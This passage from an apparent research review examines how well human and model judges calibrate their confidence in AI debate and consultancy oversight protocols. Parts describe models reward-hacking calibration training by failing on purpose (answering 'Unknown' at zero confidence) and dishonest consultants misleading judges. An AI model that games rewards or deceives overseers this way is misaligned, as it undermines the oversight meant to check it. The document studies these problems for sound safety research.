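Instructions in their prompts can also affect how a judge handles doubt. Under the original prompt for the programming tasks, the judge had to lean toward "correct" when in doubt, but also treat the speaker's defence of its own answer as biased and look for a concrete failure. Removing these and other instructions raised one judge's macro-F1 in consultancy from 0.69 to 0.77. Anyone who adds a request for a probability to an existing prompt should remove rules like these, because a judge following them acts on its uncertainty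 instead of reporting it.

In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, model judges that played a person with a given background and set of beliefs gave a verdict and then a confidence from 1 to 100, where 100 meant completely certain. Judges without such a persona gave only a verdict. The researchers compared the model judges by accuracy, and the best group with personas reached 78.5% in debates. As with the human judges' confidence scale, the prompt did not explain what number a judge who was guessing should enter.

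Measurements on newer models therefore come mostly from related tasks, and they vary widely. In the study of programming attempts, calibration error ranged from 0.052 to 0.374 across judges and conditions. DeepSeek's probabilities had a Brier score of 0.072, and those from OpenAI's model scored 0.167. With differences this large, an experimenter can't tell in advance whether a new judge will be as overconfident as GPT-4-Turbo was.

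### Agents that rate their own answers

Some papers use "debate" differently, to mean that several copies of a model discuss a question and each then rates its confidence in its own verdict. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) studied three GPT-5.5 agents that decided whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. One was told to look for faults, one to defend the claim and one to check the details. Each gave a verdict with a confidence, read the others' arguments and then answered again.

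The agents' confidence was a weak predictor of whether they were right. After the second round, a correct verdict had a higher confidence than a wrong one only 61% of the time (chance is 50%). Verdicts with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time, but those at 0.9 or above were right only about 58% of the time. An agent's second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with its first-round confidence, but at only 0.10 with being correct.

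These figures don't apply to a judge in a debate. The agents had roles to play and had already argued for a verdict before they rated it, while a debate judge hasn't taken a side. All three agents also saw the same evidence, but in the hidden-story task the judge learns nearly everything from the debaters. Ji's result is better evidence about debaters, and it suggests that we shouldn't trust their own confidence.

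### Where the overconfidence comes from

Training is the most likely reason for extreme token probabilities. Suppose training gives the model 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Its average reward is then the probability that it writes the right answer. A human judge paid by that rule does best by reporting an extreme probability, and the model likewise does best by writing its favoured answer every time. Training pushes it to do so even if it has good information about how uncertain the question is.

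*Hearsay or Fact?* cites a 2025 theoretical analysis that similarly concludes that right-or-wrong grading rewards models for guessing when they should express uncertainty. Training on people's ratings might also make models sound surer if raters like confident answers. The further training by Arnesen and colleagues fits this explanation, since it moved the token probabilities away from 0% and 100%. But none of these studies compared a model on the same debates before and after its original training, so the expectation that GPT-4-Base would be better calibrated was not tested.

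Landesberg blames the answer format. A model that can answer only "A" or "B" has to pick one, and the token probability measures how sure it is of that letter. Asking for a probability makes the model consider how uncertain the question is. This could explain why the two methods gave such different results on the same pairs, but it can't explain why GPT-4-Turbo was also overconfident when Arnesen and colleagues asked for probabilities directly. More deliberation doesn't reliably fix the problem either. On 300 prompts, Landesberg's judge was 35% accurate with step-by-step reasoning and 39% without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

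A model judge may also have prior knowledge or mistaken beliefs about the question before the debate starts. In the hidden-story task, model judges that saw only the question and the two answers were right 48% of the time, so prior knowledge was of little use, but they could still have been confident in their guesses. With factual claims or computer programs, a model is more likely to favor an answer already. When Elasky and colleagues showed their judges an answer with no arguments, Opus 4.5 rejected too many correct answers, while judges from the Qwen and Gemini families accepted too many wrong ones.

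An experimenter can measure how much a debate changes a judge's probability more cleanly with models than with people, who may stick to an answer they have already given. A model can give its prior in one call and judge the debate in a new call that doesn't include the first answer. Carro and colleagues found that the effect of debate on weaker models ranged from significant gains in accuracy to losses, so the prior is needed to tell whether the debate improved a confident judge's answer.

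The explanation for overconfidence most specific to debate and consultancy is that the judge reads persuasive text. Khan and colleagues found that model judges favoured longer arguments and sometimes believed quotes that the software had not verified, despite instructions to trust only verified ones. Elasky and colleagues read samples of their judges' explanations to see whether the judges had checked the answer for themselves. In one of the pairings where debate didn't help, the judge had checked the answer in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard one side, but in only 16% to 31% when a critic took part. A judge that summarises the speakers' claims without checking them has little reason to doubt a fluent argument.

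But persuasion can't fully explain the overconfidence. People who read the same debates as GPT-4-Turbo were underconfident, so the arguments alone do not make a judge too sure. Landesberg's judge was also badly overconfident in its token probabilities when no expert was trying to persuade it. It seems likely that training makes token probabilities extreme in any task, and that one-sided arguments then lead the judge to be extreme about the wrong answer more often. That would also fit the very low accuracy of model judges in consultancies. There is too little evidence on stated probabilities to tell whether the same causes apply.

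### A procedure for a new judge

A reasonable starting point is to let the judge reason, then ask for the probability that A is the correct answer, as a whole number from 1 to 99. The experimenter does this four times in each order and averages the eight probabilities. Averaging accounts for position effects and variation in the judge's reasoning, and the method works with models whose token probabilities are unavailable. None of the studies above tested this exact combination.

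The main drawback is that the judge has to read the transcript eight times. For 400 debates, that means 3,200 calls and up to 2.9 million words of reading at the 900-word limit Khan and colleagues set for their transcripts. If that is too much, making one call in each order is better than making two in the same order, because repeating the same order can't reveal a preference for one position. Two more calls without the transcript, one in each order, give the judge's prior.

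The experimenter should keep the individual replies as well as the average. If the order of the answers is swapped in half the trials, a judge that gives 50% every time and a judge that gives 98% to whichever answer comes first both average 50%, but only the first judge's replies express uncertainty.

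## How to improve a judge's calibration

An experimenter can train the judge to give better probabilities, or adjust the probabilities after the judge gives them. Training might also make the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Adjustment takes less work, but it mostly changes how confident the probabilities are, not which cases the judge gets right. Both methods need cases with known answers, and both may fail when the questions or the experts change.

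### Training people

Judges in the debate studies received training, but the studies didn't isolate its effect. Michael and colleagues gave every judge feedback after each session and later held group reviews of debates that had gone wrong. Any improvement in calibration over the months could also have come from changes in protocols and participants, or from better debating, since the debaters attended the same reviews.

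Khan and colleagues withheld feedback during the final test, which stopped the judges from improving partway through the comparison of protocols. But the researchers had no untrained group, and dropping nine of the 30 judges could have changed the average calibration even if nobody had learned anything from the practice. Early and late scores also aren't comparable because of the changes between practice rounds.

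None of the human debate studies described here compared judges with and without calibration training. Michael and colleagues recommended such training for future work. The closest evidence comes from general-knowledge questions and political forecasting.

In *Training for Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgments, with detailed feedback after each. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with three sessions had the same pattern.

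The largest trials come from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that training in probability made forecasts more accurate. People learned to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers four years of the tournament and reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with an untrained group.

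Some of that gain may be better resolution. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) measured calibration directly and found that forecasters were only about 3 percentage points overconfident. Training and teamwork together reduced this to 1 point.

It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to debate. Forecasters look for their own evidence, while a debate judge sees evidence selected by experts, at least one of whom is arguing for the wrong answer. But judges in several debate studies were overconfident by much more than 3 points, so they have more room to improve.

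### A training session and a test of it

Since most of the benefit in the 1980 experiments came from the first feedback, a short session seems a reasonable start. Each judge could read 40 finished transcripts, half debates and half consultancies, and give a probability for each without seeing any answers. The questions should be as hard as the ones the judge will face later, because people who practice on easy questions learn that the highest confidence is always safe.

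The judge then sees how often they were right at low, medium and high confidence, separately for debates and consultancies. Narrower bands would contain too few judgments to be informative. Next, the judge rereads every case where they were more than 90% sure and wrong. In the 2023 study, judges had missed a clear argument by the honest debater in 38% of the debates they got wrong, and the dishonest debater had played on a false intuition in 29%. Rereading can reveal both kinds of mistake. For consultancies, the trainer should also explain why the judge should infer little from a consultant offering no contrary evidence.

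To test the session, the experimenter randomly assigns judges to receive this training or to read the same material without the answers. All the judges then assess new transcripts about new stories, without feedback. Some of the transcripts should come from experts the judges haven't seen before. The results should include accuracy and resolution as well as calibration, in case the training has only taught judges to say 60% every time.

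Such a trial would need many judges to detect an effect like the one in forecasting. Suppose the average Brier score is 0.16, training improves it by 8%, and each judge completes 40 transcripts before the training and 40 after it. The trial would then need roughly 250 judges in each group to detect the improvement four times out of five. With 20 in each group, it would reliably detect only an improvement of more than a quarter (own arithmetic), so a small trial that found no effect would not show that training is useless.

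### Correcting the numbers afterwards

*Recalibration* means learning from past cases how a judge's stated probabilities relate to the truth, then adjusting new ones accordingly. The simplest common method for models is *temperature scaling*, which divides the log-odds of every probability by the same number T:

corrected log-odds = ln(p/(1 − p)) / T

A judge who says 98% has log-odds of ln(0.98/0.02), or 3.89. Dividing by a temperature of 3 gives 1.30, which is a probability of about 79%. This temperature is separate from the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words.

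To find T, the experimenter takes debates with known answers and picks the value that gives the corrected probabilities the best average log score. Here are 100 invented cases:

| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Corrected confidence (T = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 60 | 47 (78%) | 79% |
| 80% | 40 | 25 (63%) | 61% |

The best temperature here is almost exactly 3. It raises the average log score from −1.18, which is worse than always saying 50%, to −0.83, which is slightly better than the constant-confidence baseline of −0.86.

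With a hundred cases, the temperature is still uncertain. In this example, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected value of a stated 98% runs from about 67% to 87%. With 400 cases, it would run from about 73% to 83% (own arithmetic). Both ranges would be wider if many of the questions came from the same stories.

Temperature scaling divides every case's log-odds by the same positive number, so it never changes the order of the cases. Those at 98% still rank above those at 80%. The verdicts stay the same too, because 50% has log-odds of zero and doesn't move. A user who wants the 60 safest answers therefore picks the same 60 as before, including the 13 wrong ones. The correction helps the user estimate how many of the 60 are wrong, but not identify which ones.

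The method also works on people's probabilities. Khan and colleagues' judges were underconfident in debates, so their probabilities need a temperature below 1. For example, dividing the log-odds by 0.5 raises 65% to about 78%. But a single temperature can't correct the probabilities of judges who are underconfident below 90% and overconfident above it, as in the 2023 human debates. Correcting those requires a more flexible curve and more cases to fit it.

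In a consultancy, a judge may lean toward the consultant's answer, and order averaging doesn't remove this lean. The experimenter can correct it by subtracting a constant from the judge's log-odds for that answer before dividing by the temperature. Suppose a judge gives the consultant's answer 80% even when the argument is worthless. Subtracting 1.39, the log-odds of 80%, turns 80% into 50%, 95% into 83% and 70% into 37%. The change from 70% to 37% reverses the verdict, so this correction, unlike temperature scaling, can also change the judge's accuracy.

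### How well simple corrections work

In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) tested a one-number correction of this kind on model judges that compared chatbots' answers. Each judge marked both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria. The researchers multiplied the average difference in marks by a constant fitted to human votes, then converted the result to a probability that people would prefer one answer. They used these probabilities to rate 55 chatbots with Elo, the chess rating system.

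When the judges gave bare verdicts instead of calibrated probabilities, they mostly ranked the chatbots in the right order but exaggerated the differences between them, because a bare verdict treats a narrow preference like a decisive one. The average error was between 27.5 and 63.4 Elo points, depending on the judge. With calibrated probabilities, it was 17.9 points for chatbots left out of the fitting. A difference of 63 points means winning about 59% of comparisons, and 18 points means about 53% (own arithmetic).

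More flexible corrections need more labelled cases. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compared ways of combining the outputs of up to seven model judges. One method learned a separate prediction for every pattern of outputs, while the simpler methods mostly combined the judges' scores using a few fitted weights. The simpler methods had a lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and in 11 of the 20 the difference was too large to attribute to chance. The pattern method did much better on artificial data in which the right answer depended on a combination of six judges, but only once it had enough labelled cases to cover nearly every pattern.

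About a hundred labelled debates are probably enough to fit only one temperature for each protocol. The experimenter should fit it on one set of cases, use a second set to choose between methods, and test the chosen method on a third. All questions about the same story should go in the same set, or the test will be too easy.

### Training a model with a proper score

Unlike temperature scaling, training can change which cases a model is sure about. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to rate its confidence in its own answers to trivia questions. The model answered first, then gave a rating from 0 to 10, and the training left the answer alone. The model's reward was the log score of that rating, with limits to keep the penalty finite.

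Training reduced the ECE from 0.35 to 0.02, while accuracy stayed at 63%. It also raised how often a right answer had a higher rating than a wrong one from 59% to 86%, counting ties as half. The model seems to have had information about its mistakes that its ratings did not reflect before training.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model's answers and confidence together. The reward was 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. They compared this with ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, using questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% with the new reward and 63.0% with the ordinary one. The ECE was 0.03 with the new reward and 0.37 with the ordinary one. A model that always said 100% and was wrong 37% of the time would also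 have an ECE of 0.37. Asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its ECE only to 0.34.

The correctness point is necessary when a model chooses its own answer. Suppose the model has a chance p of being right and honestly reports p. Under the Brier score alone, its expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 at 50% but 0 if the model gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and reports 0%. It can therefore get a perfect score by failing on purpose. With the extra point, the expected reward is

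p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model gains by answering as well as it can.

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that models do exploit this. When they trained a small model on the Brier or log score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero. In some runs, the model ended up giving replies such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

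Giving the Brier score double weight made the expected reward p(2p − 1), which is negative when p, the chance of a correct answer, is below 50%. Deliberate failure should therefore increase the reward only on hard questions. In one dataset, accuracy fell from 21% to 10% on the hardest questions and from 63% to 53% on the easiest. The log score reduced accuracy more at full weight, but caused no visible loss at a small weight.

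A debate judge that reports only the probability that A is correct has no separate answer to get wrong on purpose, since 30% for A and 70% for B are the same report. The expected Brier score of an honest report q is q(1 − q), where lower is better. This falls as q moves away from 50%, so the judge gains by reading the debate more carefully. A plain proper scoring rule should therefore be a safe reward, as long as unusable replies score worse than any usable one. Bani-Harouni and colleagues gave unusable replies −3 on a scale that otherwise ran from −1 to 1.

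Published training results for debate judges are scarcer. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from the 2023 human debates. Its accuracy as a judge improved when it was trained to predict only the correct answer, but fell when it was trained to imitate the human judges' reasoning. Khan and colleagues did not report how the training affected its calibration. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a log score and a reward for correct answers to train models that discuss a question with one another. Those models answer the question themselves and do not judge between experts.

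Michael and colleagues suggested training a model judge to predict either the correct answers or human judges' credences. A model trained to predict people's credences will also learn their overconfidence. If it is trained on the correct answers instead, it may learn to rely on its own knowledge and ignore the debate, a serious risk with public-domain stories that it may have read in training. Comparing its probabilities with and without the transcript would show whether it is ignoring the debate.

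### When the questions or the experts change

The main objection to all these methods is that the experimenter can fit them only on questions with known answers, while debate is meant to help with questions whose answers are unknown. Suppose a judge assigns 98% to its answers on both easy and hard questions. A temperature of 3 lowers this to 79%, which is well calibrated for questions the judge gets right 79% of the time. If the judge gets harder questions right only 60% of the time, the corrected figure is still 19 points too high for them.

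Both training studies tested their methods on new kinds of questions. The table gives the ECE. The probe reads the model's internal activity, and the separate classifier is a second model trained to rate the first model's answers.

| Study | Method | Training task | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Rewarded for correct answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Damani and colleagues | Correctness and Brier score | 0.03 | 0.21 |
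| Damani and colleagues | Separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | No confidence training | 0.35 | 0.45 (medicine), 0.28 (common sense) |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Log score | 0.02 | 0.11 (medicine), 0.29 (common sense) |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Trained probe | 0.02 | 0.21 (medicine), 0.48 (common sense) |

Training with a proper score usually helped on new questions, but much less than on familiar ones. On the common-sense questions it barely changed the ECE, though the ratings became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe was nearly perfect on its own task, but on the common-sense questions it was much worse than no correction. A good result on familiar questions is therefore weak evidence of good performance on other questions.

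Nobody in these experiments was trying to mislead the model, but in debate and consultancy, the experts may become better at persuading the judge. When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, model judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. If the judge's confidence stays the same, a correction fitted before the experts improved would leave it underconfident in debates and overconfident in consultancies.

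In the 2023 sessions, judges who sided with GPT-4 were right about 85% of the time, assuming it defended right and wrong answers equally often. Judges who sided with human consultants, who were better at deceiving them, were right about 69% of the time (own arithmetic). A correction fitted on the GPT-4 sessions would therefore have made judges about 16 percentage points too confident when they agreed with a human consultant. The true difference could be much smaller or larger, because there were only about 30 judgments siding with GPT-4 and 60 siding with human consultants.

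For this reason, the experimenter should plot separate calibration curves for debate and consultancy, and split the consultancies by whether the judge sided with the consultant. A user can see which side the judge took, so each group can have its own correction. Splitting the consultancies by whether the consultant was right can also show whether dishonest consultants cause most of the overconfidence. That split is useful only for diagnosis, because a user won't know which consultants are right. Its two curves also don't have to match the diagonal, because even a calibrated judge can look underconfident when the consultant is right and overconfident when the consultant is wrong. This can happen if the judge often leans slightly toward the consultant's answer and occasionally rejects it outright.

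A judge's calibration can be checked without an answer key if a coin toss decides which answer the consultant defends. A calibrated judge's credences in the defended answers must then average about 50%. An average of 65% over 100 sessions would show that the judge trusts consultants too much, since chance would rarely move the average by more than about 6 points (own arithmetic). Passing the check doesn't show that a judge is good, because a judge who always says 50% would also pass.

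The experimenter should refit the correction whenever the expert model, its prompt or its method of choosing arguments changes. Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness by how often a judge picked an expert's answer, a measure that needs no answer key. If that rate rises against a fixed set of opponents, the old correction may be out of date, even if nobody has announced a change.

To estimate how badly a correction might fail on harder questions, the experimenter can fit it on the easier half of the labelled questions and the weaker experts, then test it on the harder half and the stronger experts. If answers given a 79% probability are correct only 65% of the time in that test, the user should expect errors at least that large on questions harder than any in the set. Michael and colleagues proposed continuing to train the model judge on new human judgments as the debaters improve and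 the topics change. This keeps the judge up to date with what people believe after a debate, but it can't show whether those people are overconfident on questions nobody can check.

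## Whether scoring confidence changes which protocol looks better

In most of the human studies, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Scoring their confidence as well can widen debate's lead, shrink it or reverse it. Two studies published enough figures to show where the change comes from.

### Right three times in four, but no better than a coin flip

Michael and colleagues used a charged log score, under which a judge who said 50% before reading anything and stopped there would have scored −1. Judges were right in at least 74% of sessions in each of the four settings, but their average score beat −1 only in human debates. The researchers remarked that in the other three settings, the average judge would have done better to flip a coin at the start.

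The table breaks down the points lost relative to the constant-confidence baseline. The loss to rounds is 0.05 times the average number of rounds, which was 2.7 in human debates, 4.0 in human consultancies, 3.8 in GPT-4 debates and 4.2 in GPT-4 consultancies. The rest is the net loss from the judges' confidence. The last three columns are this report's own calculations.

| Setting | Accuracy | Average score | Constant-confidence baseline | Lost to confidence | Lost to rounds |
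|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | −0.89 | −0.63 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Human consultancy | 74% | −1.24 | −0.83 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 debate | 78% | −1.20 | −0.76 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 80% | −1.16 | −0.72 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

If the first round carried no penalty, each loss due to rounds is 0.05 smaller and each loss due to confidence is 0.05 larger, so the differences between settings do not change.

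Without the per-round penalty, the scores would have been about −0.76 for human debate, −1.04 for human consultancy, −1.01 for GPT-4 debate and −0.95 for GPT-4 consultancy. So the penalty explains why GPT-4 consultancy fell below −1, the score for always answering 50%. Human consultancy and GPT-4 debate would have fallen below −1 anyway. Confident mistakes must be the main cause, because the log score penalizes them so heavily. A judge who was right 74% of the time and said 92% in every session would have scored about the same as the human consultancy judges did before the penalty.

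The judges' verdicts on the human consultancies were useful, even though the probabilities they gave were no more informative than a coin flip. Someone who ignored those probabilities and assigned 74% to each verdict would have scored −0.83.

The four settings rank in the same order by score as by accuracy, but the gaps between them change. Human debate beat human consultancy by 0.35 in average score, of which 0.19 comes from accuracy, 0.09 from confidence and 0.07 from shorter sessions. Human debate led GPT-4 consultancy by four percentage points in accuracy and by 0.27 in average score, and accuracy accounts for just a third of that score lead.

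The confidence part is the least secure. Michael and colleagues also reported how much judges learned per round, 0.09 bits in human debates and 0.01 in human consultancies. Multiplying these figures by the average number of rounds and adding the results to a starting score of −1 gives −0.76 for debate, as before, but −0.96 for consultancy instead of −1.04. On those figures, confidence lowered the scores of the two protocols by almost the same amount. Rounding can't explain the 0.08 difference between the two consultancy scores. The researchers may have averaged the bits per round session by session, so that a big loss at the end of a long consultancy counted for less.

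A few sessions could also have produced the difference. If two judges who put 99% on a wrong answer in human consultancy had put 50% on it instead, the average score for that protocol would have risen by 0.12, more than the whole difference in confidence. The standard error of the gap in average score is around 0.2, treating sessions as independent (own arithmetic), so even the full gap of 0.35 might be due to chance. The difference in the number of rounds is much better established (p < 0.0001), though it adds the least to the gap.

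The researchers chose the size of the per-round penalty, but it has little effect on which protocol ranks first. Human debate had both the best score without the penalty and the shortest sessions, so it would lead whatever the penalty's size. Its score would fall below −1 only if the penalty reached about 0.09 per round.

### COVID-19 claims, where confidence mattered more

We can split the Brier scores of Rahman and colleagues the same way, where lower is better. Their judges also gave ratings before the sessions, so we can see what each protocol changed. We calculated the last two columns ourselves.

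| | Accuracy | Brier score | Baseline | Cost of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 63.2% | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.039 |
| After debate | 70.1% | 0.231 | 0.210 | 0.021 |
| Before consultancy | 61.4% | 0.266 | 0.237 | 0.029 |
| After consultancy | 60.0% | 0.335 | 0.240 | 0.095 |

After the sessions, debate's Brier score was 0.104 better than consultancy's. Accuracy accounts for 0.030 of that difference and confidence for 0.074, or about 70%. The debate judges' confidence errors worsened their score as much as if they had been 15 percentage points overconfident every time. For the consultancy judges, the equivalent was 31 points.

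Consultancy lowered these judges' accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points but more than tripled the scoring penalty from their confidence. The larger penalty accounted for nearly all the harm, so a study that counted only verdicts would have missed most of it. Debate raised accuracy and reduced the confidence penalty, with a little over half of the total gain coming from accuracy.

These figures are uncertain because of how the debate judges were selected and because the rating scale is unclear. Stretching the ratings so that 0 becomes 50% would make confident judges look even more overconfident, and would probably worsen the consultancy scores more because consultancy judges were wrong more often. The split between accuracy and confidence would shift, but confidence would likely remain the larger part.

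In the story debates, accuracy made up about two thirds of the gap once we set the rounds aside. A likely reason for the difference between the studies is their subject matter. Many judges of the COVID-19 claims already had an opinion, and a consultant who agreed with it could make them surer without changing their verdict. The choice of score doesn't explain the difference, since the log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily and should have made confidence look more important in the story debates.

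Some of the 0.074 may arise because judges didn't lower their confidence in a setting that warranted less trust. A judge who always says 90%, whatever the protocol, loses 0.04 to overconfidence at 70.1% accuracy and 0.09 at 60.0%.

### A lower Brier score with worse calibration

Higher accuracy alone could have produced the lower Brier scores that Khan and colleagues took as a sign of better calibration in debate. If their judges had been perfectly calibrated in both protocols, saying 88% after every debate and 78% after every consultancy (their actual accuracies), the scores would have been 0.106 for debate and 0.172 for consultancy, a gap of 0.066 with no difference in calibration.

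Debate could score better even if its judges were worse calibrated. A debate judge who was right 88% of the time but always said 75% would be underconfident by 13 points and would score 0.123, which is still better than the perfectly calibrated consultancy judge's score. This case is plausible, since Khan and colleagues' debate judges were in fact underconfident. Subtracting each protocol's own baseline doesn't isolate calibration, because the remainder also depends on how well the judge's confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones.

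### When the ranking changes

The ranking reverses only if judges' confidence adds enough extra to the more accurate protocol's Brier score to outweigh its advantage in the baseline. This is more likely when accuracies are near 50%, where the baseline hardly changes with accuracy, than when they are high, where it changes quickly. Going from 80% to 89% accuracy improves the baseline Brier score by 0.062. Carro and colleagues found a gap of almost the same size, 57.6% after debate against 48.8% after consultancy, but it improves the baseline by only 0.006. In a study like that one, the ranking by Brier score depends almost entirely on confidence. An experimenter who expects accuracies near 50% should know this before choosing the Brier score as the main measure.

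In Recchia and colleagues' first study, the group with the higher accuracy had the worse Brier score. People who had read a model's arguments for both answers before talking to it were right on 73% of questions, and people who had only talked to it were right on 69%, a difference that could be chance. But the people who had read both sides had a Brier score of 0.376, against 0.329 for the others (p = 0.006). These may be doubled Brier scores, so they are safer to compare with each other than with the ones above. Higher accuracy alone would have improved the two-sided group's score by about 0.017, or 0.034 if doubled, so their confidence must have worsened it by much more than that.

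The researchers attributed the reversal to the model being right 75% of the time. People who hadn't read the opposing arguments trusted it more and usually deferred to it, which helped them. The researchers added that the result may not hold where the model is wrong more often.

This explanation seems incomplete. On average, people who had read both sides moved toward the model's answer by 1.07 in log-odds, and the others moved by 1.60. Those shifts would raise a starting probability of 50% to 74% and 83%. For a model that is right 75% of the time, the smaller shift is better calibrated. The people who read both sides probably also varied more from question to question, in ways that had little to do with whether the model was right. A Brier score penalises that kind of variation.

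Scoring confidence has little effect on the comparison between protocols when judges are similarly miscalibrated under both. In the 2023 sessions with GPT-4, consultancy led debate by two percentage points in accuracy and by 0.04 in average score, and nearly all of the score difference came from accuracy. Judges were overconfident under both protocols, which lowered their average scores by about the same amount.

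### Measuring the reward for honesty

Accuracy and proper scores both measure how well the judge does. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argued that this is the wrong target if the purpose is to train honest AI systems. They proposed to measure how much more an expert earns by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood, and called this the *agent score difference*:

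ln p(true) − ln p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the right answer after hearing an expert argue for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the wrong answer after hearing an expert argue for that one. They come from separate sessions, so they needn't add up to 100%. In the researchers' example, a judge assigns 0.8 to a truthful expert's answer and 0.6 to a lying expert's answer, which gives ln(0.8) − ln(0.6) = 0.29.

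A judge who always gave those two replies would side with the expert in both sessions and be right only half the time, no better than guessing. The measure is still positive because the truthful expert persuades the judge more than the liar does, so training on these probabilities would push a model toward the truth.

The reverse can also happen. The researchers imagined a protocol in which the expert picks an answer and the judge always believes it. In their trials on grade-school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time, so this judge would be over 90% accurate. But the protocol provides no oversight, and its agent score difference is ln(1) − ln(1) = 0.

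In a debate where two copies of a model write their arguments at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater we are interested in. The two probabilities therefore add up to 100%, and the measure becomes the log-odds of the right answer. If the judge gives the right answer 80%, the log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

The researchers tested the measure on 100 mathematics problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The experts were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, and the two Claude models worked both with and without a calculator. The published results use a version based on the Brier score, which avoids infinite values. Multiplying out the squares reduces this version to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)), so its maximum is 2 (this report's algebra).

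| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, no expert | 1.235 |
| One expert's argument, no questions | 1.229 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.283 to 0.367 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.366 to 1.423 |

Debate scored highest, but only slightly above a judge working alone. The figures imply that the judge assigned the right answer an average probability of about 81% without help and 84% to 86% after a debate. The problems were easy enough that the judge could solve most of them on its own.

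Judges did far worse with a consultant than with no expert. With a single argument and no questions, they did almost as well as they did alone, so the researchers suspected that talking to the consultant exposed judges to manipulation. That is possible, but the consultants also had a different prompt from the experts who gave a single argument. Their prompt said that it didn't matter whether their answer was correct and that their sole goal was to convince the judge. Recchia and colleagues noted that Khan and colleagues found little difference between consultancies with and without a human questioner. A fair test would keep the prompt fixed and vary only whether the judge can ask questions.

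The measure rewards overconfidence, which is a serious weakness for anyone interested in calibration. The two judges from the beginning are both right in 80% of debates, but one always says 80% and the other always says 99%. The Brier version gives the first judge's protocol 0.72 and the second's 1.18, while every proper score ranks them the other way. The Brier version is linear in the judge's probabilities, so a more extreme report helps on any question where the judge is more likely right than wrong. The logarithmic version has the same fault (own arithmetic).

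This may have affected the results. GPT-4o mini's prompt asked it to reply with just the symbol of an answer, so its probabilities were presumably token probabilities, which tend to be extreme. The agent score difference is useful for testing whether a protocol rewards honest experts, but an experimenter should never use it to pay or train the judge, and should report a proper score alongside it.

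### Is assigned consultancy too easy to beat?

Consultancy may be too weak a baseline for debate when a coin toss assigns the consultant's answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, building on a remark by Kenton and colleagues, argue that saying debate beats this kind of consultancy amounts to saying that hearing both sides is better than hearing only one side, which is wrong half the time.

In the published figures, whether debate beats consultancy can depend on the coin toss. Judges in the human consultancies of 2023 sided with 40% of the consultants who argued for the wrong answer, and the overall accuracy implies that they sided with about 88% of those who argued for the right one. Suppose the same judges responded the same way to consultants who were right 88% of the time, like Kenton and colleagues' open consultants on tasks with a hidden article. Accuracy would be 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 ×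 0.60, or about 85%, slightly above the 84% for debate. On the COVID-19 claims, the same calculation gives 78% for consultancy, above debate's 70% (own arithmetic).

The ranking by accuracy can reverse when consultants are right more often, even if judges weigh arguments the same way. Debate keeps its lead only while consultants are right less than about 86% of the time in the first study and 70% in the second. Kenton and colleagues found this reversal with model judges. On tasks where the article was hidden from the judge, debate was more accurate when the researchers assigned the answer to argue for, but consultancy was more accurate when the expert chose it.

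The consultant's record also changes what a calibrated judge should believe after hearing the argument. At the 2023 rates, a consultant who is right persuades the judge 0.88/0.40 = 2.2 times as often as one who is wrong, so the judge's agreement multiplies the odds that the consultant is right by 2.2. Rejection multiplies those odds by 0.12/0.60 = 0.2.

| Credence in the consultant's answer | Consultant right 50% of the time | Consultant right 88% of the time |
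|---|---|---|
| Before the argument | 50% | 88% |
| Argument convinces the judge | 69% | 94% |
| Argument fails to convince the judge | 17% | 59% |

Surprisingly, the last row shows that when a consultant is usually right, a judge who finds the argument unconvincing should still think the answer is more likely right than wrong. Such a judge would do better to accept the answer based on the consultant's record than to reject it based on the argument.

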